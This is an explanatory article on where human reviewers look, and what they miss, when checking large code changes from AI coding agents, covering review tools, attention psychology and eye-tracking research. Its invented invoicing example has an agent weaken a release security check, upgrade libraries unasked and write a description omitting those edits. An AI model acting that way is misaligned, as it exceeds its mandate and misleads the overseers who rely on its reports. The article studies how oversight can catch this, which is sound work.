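# Where human reviewers look when they check large code changes written by AI agents

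## How an agent's change reaches a human reviewer

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. Reviewers look for defects, ask for clearer code, suggest other designs and keep up with what their colleagues are building. The author is increasingly a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits a finished change with little step-by-step direction. A person often still has to decide whether to accept the change.

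The changes are also getting bigger. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines of code per change merged by a person rose 105.9% in a year. Each developer also produced 51% more changes a month, and the paper attributes over 80% of the growth to agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer produced about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. These numbers come from one company, but *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites an analysis by the developer-productivity firm DX in which the median proposed change also grew, by 64%.

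### Diffs, hunks and pull requests

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and their history. An author works on a branch, a separate line of that history, and saves the work there as commits, each with a short message. A diff shows the lines the author added and removed.

Suppose a British customer of an invoicing program types 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, and receives an invoice dated March 4. This diff (the program is invented) repairs the function that reads the date:

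```diff
@@ -8,4 +8,6 @@
-export function parseDate(text) {
-  const [month, day, year] = text.split("/").map(Number);
+export function parseDate(text, dayFirst) {
+  const parts = text.split("/").map(Number);
+  const [day, month] = dayFirst ? parts : [parts[1], parts[0]];
+  const year = parts[2];
   return new Date(year, month - 1, day);
 }
```

A minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign marks an added line, and the remaining lines are unchanged context. The top line shows that the four lines starting at line 8 become six. A contiguous block of changed lines like this is called a hunk, and a file with edits in three distant places has three hunks.

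A pull request is a diff submitted with a title and description for review before anyone merges it into the main code. Engineers at Meta call the whole proposal a "diff", and in Gerrit, an open-source review tool, the term is "change".

### From instruction to merge

The developer who receives the customer's complaint files it as an issue and assigns it to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. The agent gets the issue's title, description and existing comments, plus any extra instructions, which GitHub says can name files the agent should not touch. But *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark paper, starts from the observation that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the scope of the task from context.

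The agent then reads the repository, makes a plan and edits files on its own branch. A person can monitor the agent at this stage too, but doesn't have to. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes a live log of the agent's actions, status messages in the pull request and a button that stops the session.

When the agent finishes its work, it asks the developer for a review. By default, the project's automated workflows, such as builds and tests, do not run on the pull request until someone clicks a button. GitHub asks that person to inspect the changes first, especially edits to the workflow files, because workflows can have access to secrets. A project can change a setting so that workflows start automatically. An AI reviewer may also comment before any human does.

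A human reviewer then opens the diff, comments on lines, and approves the pull request or requests changes. The agent can push more commits in response to comments, so the code may change after the reviewer has read it. A repository can automatically cancel earlier approvals when new commits are pushed. Without that setting, an approval can still apply to code the reviewer never saw.

Who gives the final approval matters for spotting unrequested edits. According to GitHub, if a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who assigned the agent its task does not count, so someone else must approve. That reviewer did not write the instruction and has to work out what it was from the issue and the description. If a repository has no such rule, the developer who gave the instruction may be the only person who reads the change, and administrators can merge it without an approving review.

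Adams and colleagues describe RADAR, a Meta system that lands some automated changes without human review. A change qualifies if its source has a good record, a model predicts low risk and an AI reviewer finds nothing worrying. A person can still reject the change during a short delay. RADAR had landed over 331,000 changes by the time of the paper, including some written by people. It sends changes that fail its checks to human reviewers, so the changes they see should be riskier than average.

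### A change of 30 files

In the invoicing example, the agent fixes the date bug and returns this:

| Part of the change | Files | Lines added or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Date parser (`src/dates`) | 1 | 6 |
| Code that calls the parser and must now pass the date order (`src/invoices`) | 4 | 8 |
| Reporting module, reformatted (`src/reports`) | 12 | 1,140 |
| Tests of the fix (`tests`) | 2 | 60 |
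| Tests of unrelated functions (`tests`) | 9 | 350 |
| Build configuration (`tools/build.yaml`) | 1 | 2 |
| Lockfile (`package-lock.json`) | 1 | 820 |

The lockfile records the exact version of every outside library the program uses. The agent ran an install command, and 14 libraries moved to newer versions. The build configuration controls how the code becomes a release. It used to stop a release if a library had a known security hole, but after the agent's one-line edit it only prints a warning.

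The agent also wrote the description: "Fixes day-first dates, updates callers, adds tests and tidies formatting." This description is part of the agent's self-report, which also includes its commit messages and closing summary. It is accurate but omits the changes to the lockfile and the build configuration.

### What the review page shows

On GitHub, the reviewer sees the description first and opens the diff in a second tab, "Files changed". In January 2026, GitHub made a redesigned version of that tab the default (GitHub, 2026). It has a panel that shows the description on the same page as the diff, so the reviewer can keep the agent's account of the change in view while reading the code.

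A file tree lists the files by path. GitHub's *Pull request “Files changed” public preview experience* (2025) describes a 2025 update that puts folders before loose files at the same level. In the example, the parser comes first, the build configuration twenty-ninth and the lockfile last. The order follows the folder names and doesn't reflect the files' importance, though experiments suggest that reviewers look less closely at files further down.

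The size of a change also affects what a reviewer sees. According to GitHub's *Repository limits*, the page automatically loads up to 400 lines or 20 KB of any one file's diff, and shows at most 300 files, 20,000 lines or 1 MB for the whole pull request. The example, at 2,386 lines, is well below the pull request limits, so the build edit is on the page but hard to find. GitHub (2026) lifted a similar cap of 300 files or 20,000 lines for its AI reviewer in August, so the AI reviewer can cover a change that is too large for a person to see in full in the browser under the documented limits. An experimental mode for large pull requests keeps only part of the diff in the browser at a time, so a search for a function name may miss it.

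Other features hide parts of a change. A project can mark files as generated, meaning that a program wrote them, and GitHub then hides their diffs by default. If the invoicing project marks its lockfile this way, the reviewer sees only a file name and must click to see the 820 lines. A separate view summarises changes to libraries, but GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends checking the raw diff too, because the summary can leave things out. Reviewers can also hide whitespace differences. In the reformatted module, this would hide lines where the agent changed only the indentation, but would still show code that it moved onto different lines.

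Each file in a GitHub pull request has a "Viewed" checkbox. Ticking it collapses the file and advances a progress bar, and GitHub clears the tick if the file changes later. A reviewer can tick the box without reading the file, so the tick is not proof that they read it.

Gerrit emphasizes the author's text even more. Its guide, *Review UI*, calls the commit message the most important information about a change, and Gerrit lists it above the code files so that reviewers can comment on it. Each file has a "reviewed" checkbox, which users can set to be ticked automatically when they open the file. Gerrit folds away unchanged code and does not fully render files of more than 4,000 lines. It also shows the size of the edit beside each file, and the guide suggests that the files with the most modifications are probably the most relevant. In the example, a reviewer following that advice would go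 first to the lockfile and the reporting module, because the parser and the build configuration are among the smallest entries on the list.

GitHub's advice for reviewing agent-written changes follows a different order from its own file display. *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends scanning the file list, then checking tests, workflows and build scripts before reading any application code, then looking for duplicated helper functions and tracing one critical path from input to output. It also suggests asking for a smaller pull request once a diff touches more than five unrelated files. A reviewer following this advice would reach `tools/build.yaml` within minutes. The advice is sensible, but it is a practitioner's checklist whose order is not based on an experiment. Manuals also generally describe what a tool displays, which may differ greatly from how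 people use it.

### Which edits are out of scope

An out-of-scope change is an edit that the task neither asked for nor required, whether or not it does harm. The edits to the four calling files are in scope because British dates stay wrong until those files pass the new argument, even though the issue never mentioned them. These edits are needed support work, and so, by convention, are the tests of the fix.

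The reformatting and the nine unrelated test files don't change how the invoicing program behaves, but they give the reviewer 1,490 more lines to read, on top of the 74 for the fix and its supporting changes. The build edit, however, allows the company to ship a library with a known vulnerability, which the user did not authorise.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) offers a way to draw these lines. It defines a user's "effective mandate" as whatever a reasonable user would think they had authorised. The two tests in its grading instructions are whether the task strictly required an action and whether such a user would be surprised or annoyed on reading the full diff. The changes to the calling files pass the first test because the task required them, while the build edit fails both. The lockfile change is harder to judge because newer libraries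 change what runs in production, but some teams upgrade them casually and wouldn't mind. Whether a user would be surprised depends on the team's habits, which a reviewer from outside the team may not know.

It is easier to measure whether an edit was needed than whether it was in scope. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, revert each block of an agent's change individually and rerun the task's tests. If the tests still pass, they count the block as unneeded. This is an imperfect proxy for an out-of-scope change. The same tests marked 33% of the code blocks in human developers' own patches as unneeded, and much of that code presumably served a purpose that no test covered. The method also classifies a reformatted line and the weakened security check the same way, so it cannot separate a harmless extra from an unauthorised effect.

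Developers were making commits that address several concerns at once before agents wrote code. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) call these commits "tangled" and studied them in ordinary bug fixes in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*. Research on how people review each other's tangled work is therefore relevant here, with the caution that a human author can usually explain why the extra edit is there.

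### How researchers measure attention

Researchers cannot observe attention directly, so they measure proxies for it. They use several of these proxies to estimate review coverage, the share of changed files or hunks that a reviewer has inspected.

Eye trackers record where on the screen a reviewer's gaze rests and for how long. They miss whether the reviewer understood what was there.

Time on screen is easier to collect, but it doesn't distinguish reading from leaving a window open. Longer times can also be hard to interpret. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a trial at Meta in which reviewers spent longer on a diff when the page showed them AI-written patches, and collapsing the patches removed the increase. Meta treated the extra time as a drawback, though a researcher interested in careful reading might have welcomed it.

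The records of real projects contain huge numbers of review comments, but these don't show what a reviewer read and accepted without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses human comments per thousand changed lines as a proxy for attention and treats a falling rate as a sign of declining attention. But the rate also falls when agents add long stretches of routine code that need no comment.

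Counting the defects reviewers find comes closest to measuring what a project wants from review. Usually the researcher plants known bugs and checks which ones reviewers report. The count doesn't measure attention to sound code, and it can't distinguish a bug the reviewer never saw from one the reviewer saw but didn't recognise. Out-of-scope edits are also hard to study this way, because many are not bugs. The weakened security check in the invoicing example works as written, and a reviewer could read that line, assume someone had asked for it, and move on without commenting.

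## What psychology predicts about reading a long diff

A reviewer can miss the weakened security check in `tools/build.yaml` by never opening the file, or by looking straight at the changed line and noticing nothing odd. Psychologists have studied both kinds of failure for decades, mostly in people searching photographs, X-rays and baggage scans. Their findings suggest where a reviewer of 30 files might miss problems, though a diff differs from a photograph in important ways.

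### Change blindness

Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between two views when nothing draws the eye to it. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, produced it with a flickering picture. Each experiment had ten observers, who knew that something would change. They saw a photograph for 240 milliseconds, then a grey blank for 80 milliseconds. After two showings, an altered version replaced the photograph, with one object or area removed, moved or recoloured. The cycle repeated until the observer pressed a key or a minute had passed.

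They still needed 10.9 seconds on average to find a change in a part of the scene that none of five other people had mentioned when describing it, and more than 50 seconds for some pictures. Changes to things that at least three of the five had mentioned took 4.7 seconds to find, although these changes were smaller on average. Without the blanks, observers found the changes in 0.9 seconds.

A change normally causes a flicker of motion that draws attention to its location. The blanks made the whole screen flicker, which masked that motion. Observers then had to check one thing after another, and they tended to check the important-looking things first. They found the change much faster when a word on the screen named the changed part in advance, so the change had been visible all along.

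Researchers still disagree about what happens to the view people had before a change. *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes* contrasts the idea that people store very little of it with the idea that they store more but soon lose it. According to *Event-related potentials reveal rapid registration of features of infrequent changes*, some gaze and forced-choice experiments suggest that people register changes they cannot report. This matters for theories of vision but less for code review, because reviewers can't object to a change they can't report.

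### What a diff fixes and what it leaves

A diff colours the changed lines, so the reviewer doesn't have to hold the old code in memory. This removes change blindness in the strict sense, but several related problems remain.

A diff doesn't show code that the agent should have changed but didn't. Suppose the invoicing program also has an import screen that calls the date parser, and the agent overlooked it. British dates would still go wrong there, but the import screen's file wouldn't appear in the diff because it has no changed lines. The reviewer would have to know about the import screen or search for other uses of the function.

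Collapsed files, such as a lockfile marked as generated, are another, because they show no coloured lines until the reviewer opens them.

Edits between review rounds most resemble the flicker task. A reviewer reads the change on Monday and asks for a correction, and the agent pushes new commits on Tuesday. The full diff still compares the branch with the main code, so it colours Monday's lines and Tuesday's lines alike. To spot an extra edit from Tuesday, the reviewer has to remember Monday's version after a day, instead of the flicker task's 80 milliseconds. A comparison of the two rounds solves this if the reviewer opens it. GitHub also helps by clearing the "Viewed" tick on the changed file, though without showing which lines changed.

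Large mechanical edits can also make the colouring less useful. In the reporting module, 1,140 lines are coloured because the agent reformatted them. If the agent had also changed a tax rate in one of those lines, the colour would not show which one. The blank screens in the flicker experiments cause a similar problem, since a signal that appears everywhere can't show where the change is. This is an analogy, which those experiments did not test.

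### Looking at a line without noticing it

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on another task. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, either a person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked among the players. Of 192 observers, 46% missed the intruder. Observers noticed the intruder less often when they kept two separate counts (45%) than when they kept one (64%).

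*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 medical papers, including an experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. More than half of those 20 had looked directly at it, so measurements of where programmers look may not show what they notice either.

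A more realistic experiment in the same review may be a better guide than the gorilla experiment. Fifty radiologists looked for lung nodules in scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass. Thirty-three did not report the mass.

The experiment most similar to reading a diff used written text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. For 44 physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 noticed it. For the other 46, it was a normal finding from an eye examination in the middle of a passage about bones, and only 10 noticed it.

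Coding agents usually write in the style of the files they edit, so an out-of-scope change will tend to resemble the eye examination more than the television quote. The build edit, for example, looks like any other line of configuration. Still, the 22% is not a forecast for code review, because nobody asked the physicians directly whether they had seen the sentence, and some may have noticed it without writing it down.

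Hults and colleagues argue that many medical studies of inattentional blindness don't strictly measure it. In their view, the object must be completely unexpected, the main task must not require people to find it, and the researchers must ask about it directly or record an action that clearly shows noticing. Radiologists who know that other diseases might be present are dividing their attention, which is a different condition. A code reviewer who has learned that agents add things is also dividing their attention.

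That distinction affects the remedy, because people can follow an instruction to look for something specific. In one study the review describes, neuroradiologists reading scans routinely missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. A reviewer asked to list every edit the issue did not call for may find more of those edits than one asked whether the date fix works.

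Spending more time on a diff may help less than one would expect. In *Now or never*, Wood and Simons (2019) doubled and tripled the time an unexpected object stayed in view, which barely changed how many people noticed it. Those who noticed it did so soon after it appeared. This is weak evidence against reading slowly, though, because the object appeared during a task, while a diff stays still and a reviewer can come back to it.

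Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts missed the large version more often than novices did. They see this as a sign of expertise, since the analysts were filtering out what didn't matter to the match. But in a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Perhaps experience helped the officers because a gun matters to their job. If so, experience would help reviewers notice the build edit mainly when they have learned to worry about build files.

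Researchers also disagree about whether people who miss these things are blind to them at all. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 25,000 people. In the first, a red line appeared while people were doing another task, and 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of these people answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Trials without an extra object showed that people, as a group, are biased towards saying "no" when asked if they noticed something.

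So a reviewer who leaves no comment on the build edit may have faintly sensed that something was off but lacked the confidence to say so. Asking directly whether the task needed the edit might bring out that doubt when an empty comment box does not.

### Rare problems

People also miss things they are looking for, especially when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had observers search pictures that somewhat resembled baggage scans. The observers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

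Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated this and then eliminated most of it by letting observers correct their answers. The task was to look for a tool among other objects. Observers who couldn't make corrections missed 10% of tools when half the displays had one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many observers had apparently noticed the tool just after pressing "absent" out of habit.

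Rarity seems to matter in slow, expert work as well, so code review may not be safe just because approving a pull request is slower than pressing a key and a reviewer can go back. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, while 30% had been missed in the clinic, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

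Mind wandering may be part of the reason people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls and were regularly asked whether their thoughts had drifted. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The study measured mind wandering but did not induce it, so cause and effect are less certain than the title implies. A reviewer's mind could easily wander while reading twelve reformatted files.

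How rare out-of-scope changes are is hard to say. Extra edits may be common, since Goel, Steenhoek and Hu found many unneeded blocks even in human patches when they ran their revert test. Harmful ones are presumably much rarer. Rarity also depends on the unit counted, as in the invoicing example, where the build edit is one file in 30 but only 2 lines in 2,386. Laboratory researchers count the share of displays that contain a target, but nobody can say in advance whether the equivalent of a display in code review is a hunk, a file or a whole pull request.

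Particular kinds of problem will be rarer still. A reviewer might see duplicated helper functions every week and a disabled security check once in a career. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

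Vague targets are also harder to find than specific ones. In *How did I miss that?*, observers searched for both specific objects and broad categories. When the category targets were rarer, observers missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific objects. A reviewer who checks a diff for "anything outside the task" is searching for a very broad category.

*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) offers an explanation for many of these errors. People collect evidence about each item they attend to, and they move on if they haven't recognised it within a short time. Deciding that an item belongs to a broad category takes more evidence, so they more often move on too early. A separate limit ends the whole search. On this account, a reviewer could read the build edit and move on before working out what it does, or stop the review before reaching it.

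Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have a poor record. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed to remove people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, including a forced delay before answering and live eye-tracker feedback showing which parts of the display people had not yet looked at. GitHub's progress bar for viewed files is a much cruder version of that feedback, so there is little reason to expect it to help reviewers find more defects.

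Mixing in extra displays with known targets and telling people afterwards where the target was did work, but it mainly helped them find targets that resembled the planted ones. If a company planted unrequested build edits in practice reviews, its reviewers might therefore get better at finding build edits but not at finding anything else.

### After the first problem

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 years of work on this effect. The older name, "satisfaction of search", comes from the idea that people feel satisfied after the first find and stop looking. Cognitive scientists adopted the more neutral name "subsequent search misses".

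The change of name reflects a disagreement about the cause. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* describes two alternatives to early stopping. People may keep looking but mainly for things similar to the first find, or the first find may use up attention and memory that they need to find the second. Tests of early stopping had given mixed results before *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reported new evidence for it. In that study, observers searched forest scenes for faint faces, some easier to see than others.

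The explanations predict different outcomes for the invoicing change. Suppose the reviewer comments on the nine unrelated test files. If early stopping is the cause, the reviewer requests changes at that point and never reaches `tools/build.yaml`. If people look for more of what they have already found, the reviewer carries on but mostly finds other superfluous tests, so a prompt to keep going would do little good.

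Code review has an advantage over a single reading of an X-ray, because a request for changes leads to another round. But if the reviewer uses the second round only to check that the agent has removed the tests, it gives no more protection than the first.

### Trust in a system that usually works

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it has been reliable. In a typical experiment, people perform several tasks in a simple flight simulator while an automated system handles one of them. They catch fewer of the system's failures when its reliability has been steady than when it has varied. In the standard review of the subject, published in 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

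A reviewer of agent-written code often works under these conditions: the agent's last 20 changes were fine, the tests pass, an AI reviewer has already commented, and other pull requests are waiting. The main difference from watching a simulator is that the reviewer doesn't have to catch a failure as it happens. How much this weakens the effect would have to be tested.

An older objection, which the engineering psychologist Neville Moray pressed, is that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. If a system rarely fails, checking it rarely may be correct, and an operator who checks at the right rate will still miss some failures. Calling a reviewer complacent requires a standard for how much they should have read.

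### When it makes sense to stop reading

A simple standard comes from weighing costs and benefits. It is worth reading a hunk as long as

(chance of a problem) × (chance of spotting it) × (cost of missing it) > cost of reading.

The left side is the loss the reviewer can expect to prevent by reading. The two files below each contain one hunk. The numbers are invented and represent what the reviewer believes before opening the file, with costs in minutes of work.

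| | Date parser | Build configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a problem | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of spotting it | 60% | 50% |
| Cost of missing it | 600 | 2,400 |
| Expected saving | 36 | 1.2 |
| Cost of reading | 3 | 2 |
| Decision | Read | Skip |

The two minutes for the build file include looking up what the setting does. The reviewer skips the file because build edits in past changes were nearly always routine maintenance, even though a problem there would do four times as much harm. Skipping it is the right decision by the reviewer's own estimates, but this edit weakens a security check, and the reviewer misses it.

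The weak point is the first number, the chance of a problem, because the reviewer has to estimate it from the file name, the description and experience before reading the code. A small error in that estimate can reverse the decision. With the other numbers unchanged, the build file becomes worth reading once the chance of a problem exceeds 1 in 600. A reviewer who skips dull-looking files also doesn't find out what was in them, so a mistaken belief that they are harmless can last until something breaks.

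Information that takes little effort to get can therefore save a lot of time. Suppose the reviewer glances at the file list and wonders why a fix for dates touched the release settings. If that raises the estimated chance of a problem to 5%, the expected saving rises to 60 minutes. Reading the lockfile would help less, because few people could spot a bad upgrade in 820 lines of version numbers. Even with a 10% chance of a problem that would take up 2,400 minutes, a 5% chance of spotting it gives an expected saving of only 12 minutes. Reading the file line by line would probably take longer than that, and an automated check would be a better use of the time.

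Satisficing, by contrast, means choosing the first option that is good enough. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s. Someone selling a house might set an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it, without trying to predict whether a better one will come. Simon argued that people usually lack the information and computing power to find the best option. This applies to reviewers too, because estimating three quantities for each of 30 files is itself a lot of work.

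A satisficing reviewer reads until the change seems sound enough to approve. In the invoicing example, that might happen at file five, after the parser and its four callers. The reviewer would then never read the build configuration, which is file 29.

Both kinds of reader miss the build edit, but for different reasons, so different remedies would help them. Moving the file to the top of the list would help the satisficing reader but do little for the reader who follows the cost-benefit rule, who would still think the file dull. A warning that the file controls release security would change that reader's estimate, but it would help the satisficing reader only if they saw it before they stopped reading. Real reviewers probably do some of both. A decline in attention down the file list is not enough to show which they are doing, because authors and tools may also put less important files last.

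### How to test this on programmers

The experiments above used students, physicians, radiologists, game players and other people who were not reviewing code. Their miss rates can't simply carry over to programmers, but the mechanisms make predictions that researchers could check with planted edits:

| Mechanism | What to vary | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Change blindness between rounds | Show the full diff again, or only what changed since the last reading | Reviewers find an edit added in round two more often with the second display |
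| Inattentional blindness | Ask reviewers to check the fix, or to list edits the issue did not request | Those checking the fix miss more unrequested edits, even in files they open |
| Low prevalence | Put the same edit after many clean changes, or after many flawed ones | Reviewers miss it more often after clean changes |
| Satisfaction of search | Add an obvious problem elsewhere in the diff | Fewer reviewers find the less obvious one |
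| Automation complacency | Give the agent a steady or an uneven record | Reviewers with other work waiting miss more after a steady record |
| Satisficing | Move the same file from the bottom of the list to the top | Reviewers find the edit more often at the top |

Some of these effects would be hard to tell apart. A long run of clean changes makes problems rare and also makes the agent look reliable, so reviewers could miss more problems because they rarely see one or because they trust the agent. One way to separate the two would be to give all reviewers the same changes and tell half of them that a person wrote the code.

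Another difficulty is that a strict test of inattentional blindness gets only one observation from each programmer. Once a reviewer has noticed a planted edit, or answered a question about it, the next one is no longer unexpected. Kates and colleagues calculated that they needed 96 physicians for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in noticing from 30% to 60%. A study with 20 professional reviewers would miss all but very large effects unless each of them reviewed many changes, which would remove the surprise.

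## Eye-tracking studies of what reviewers look at

Eye tracking can show whether a reviewer who missed a weakened security check looked at the changed line. To learn whether the reviewer noticed the change, researchers also have to record what the reviewer reports afterwards. Most studies of programmers have measured where people look much better than what they notice.

### From camera to fixation

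An eye tracker is usually a set of cameras near the monitor. The participant first looks at a series of points on the screen so that the software can match eye positions to screen positions. The tracker then records where the participant is looking, 60 times a second in several of these studies.

Software sorts these readings into fixations, which are pauses on one spot, and saccades, which are the quick movements between them. People take in most visual information during fixations, so researchers count them and add up their durations. The minimum length of a fixation is set by convention and varies between studies. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 milliseconds, or 12 readings in a row, while *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (Abid, Sharif and colleagues) uses 100. A 150-millisecond glance at the build edit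 would count as a fixation in the second study but not in the first.

Researchers then mark areas of interest, such as the description, the tests or a single function, and total the fixations in each. This is easy with a still picture, but in a code editor the lines move whenever the reader scrolls. *Tracing Software Developers' Eyes and Interactions for Change Tasks* (Kevic, Walters and colleagues, 2015) extended iTrace, an editor plug-in, to convert each gaze point into a file, a line and a piece of code as the person works. The eye tracker was accurate to half a degree, or about 6 millimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away, so the researchers enlarged the text to 20 points to tell neighbouring lines apart. Participants therefore saw fewer lines at once than usual.

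The results still need interpreting, because a long time on one function can mean interest or difficulty. Saccade length is even more ambiguous. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of thorough, line-by-line reading, but Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, predicted that people who distrust a patch would search it less efficiently and make shorter saccades.

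A fixation also doesn't prove that the person noticed anything, as shown by the radiologists who looked straight at a gorilla without seeing it. In *Beyond the Code Itself*, Ford, Behroozi and colleagues rely on the "eye-mind hypothesis", that people think about what their eyes rest on, but they accept that viewing something may not influence a decision. A reviewer may also read a line next to the one the tracker records, because sharp vision covers about two degrees, which is several lines of ordinary text.

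### Where the eye goes within code

Abid and colleagues asked 5 experienced programmers and 13 novices to summarise Java methods. The experienced programmers spent 44% of their gaze time on method calls (which made up about 38% of the code), 28% on conditions and loops (26% of the code), and 9% on method signatures (10% of the code). The novices' shares of gaze time were within two percentage points of these.

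People mostly looked at each kind of code in proportion to how much of it there was. Experts spent extra time on calls, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of characters.

In an earlier study by Paige Rodeghero and colleagues, programmers concentrated on method signatures. They read methods of up to 22 lines on their own, while programmers in the study by Abid and colleagues read methods of up to 80 lines inside complete programs. Reading habits measured on isolated snippets may therefore not hold in a real project, which is a problem for code review research because much of it uses snippets.

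People also seem to spend less time on each line as code gets longer. Peterson, Abid and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *Factors Influencing Dwell Time During Source Code Reading*. They found that people looked at methods of up to 22 lines for an average of 70 seconds (3.7 seconds a line) and at longer ones for 80 seconds (1.9 seconds a line). Part of the drop may come from the task, because writing a summary takes some looking however short the method is. Even at 1.9 seconds a line, the 2,386 lines of the invoicing change would take 75 minutes. Few reviewers are likely to spend that long on a date fix, so most will read much faster or skip parts.

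People who are trying to change code read it more selectively. Kevic and colleagues gave 12 professional developers and 10 students 20 minutes to work on each of three real bugs in JabRef, a reference manager with about 38,000 lines of code. Participants looked at an average of 32% of the lines in the methods they visited. In 319 of 688 visits, they never looked at the method's signature.

Participants often followed variables through the code. In four methods the researchers examined closely, participants moved between lines an average of 178 times, and 104 of those moves were between lines that used the same variable. The study found no significant differences between professionals and students in how they moved around the code.

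If reviewers read in the same way, someone checking the date fix would follow `dayFirst` through the parser and perhaps into the files that call it. They wouldn't reach `tools/build.yaml` this way, because it shares no variable with the fix.

Position on the page mattered more than the program's logic when people moved between methods. About 37% of these moves went to the method directly above or below, and only 4% followed a call. If the same is true of a diff, the attention the build edit gets depends on how much reviewers give its neighbours in the list, the last test file and the lockfile.

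Kevic and colleagues also logged mouse and keyboard activity. These logs showed about 6 moves between methods per task, while the eye tracker showed 73. The logs also made it look as if 23% of moves followed method calls. A study that infers attention from clicks, including clicks on GitHub's "Viewed" box, could therefore miss most shifts in attention and misjudge the reasons for the rest.

### What people look at on a pull request page

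Ford and colleagues showed 42 computer science students a mock-up of GitHub. Each student saw the profile page of an invented contributor and a page with a single commit, which added a test to a tic-tac-toe program. Some of these commits contained a bug. The students wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers analysed the gaze of ten women and ten men.

On average, these 20 people spent 57% of their fixation time on code, 32% on "technical signals" such as the pull request's title and the contributor's past work, and 10% on social signals such as the profile picture and name. Each person's share for code ranged from 21% to 86%, and five people spent about half their time or more on technical signals.

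These shares depend heavily on the study's design. One of the two pages was a profile, and the code was very short, so participants had plenty of time to look at other things. A reviewer of agent-written code has less reason to study the author's profile, because the same agent may have written the last 20 changes. The title was the closest equivalent to an agent's self-report, and it received only about 5% of all fixation time, as calculated from each participant's figures.

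The median reviewer spent 89% of their code-viewing time on the new version and 11% on the old. This may be because the commits added tests, which left little to compare. The split may also depend on whether the tool shows old and new code side by side or in a unified view.

A preference for new lines would be risky in review, because some edits only look harmful next to the lines they replaced. For example, a new line in a build configuration that prints a warning seems sensible until the reviewer sees that it replaced a line that stopped the release.

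Twelve of the 20 people made the right decision about their pull request, five made the wrong one and three didn't decide. All four of the experienced programmers who looked longest made the right decision, compared with three of the eight who looked for less time. That fits the idea that careful looking helps, but the groups are too small to show that it does.

### Labels that name the author

Reviewers might read a change differently if they know that a machine wrote it. To test this, researchers show people identical code attributed to different authors.

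Bertram and colleagues gave ten students six patches to jFreeChart, a Java program for drawing charts, and up to ten minutes for each patch. They attributed three patches to "David Gilbert", an invented developer, and three to jGenProg, a program that repairs bugs automatically. They randomly varied which patches got which label. The students could open any file in the project.

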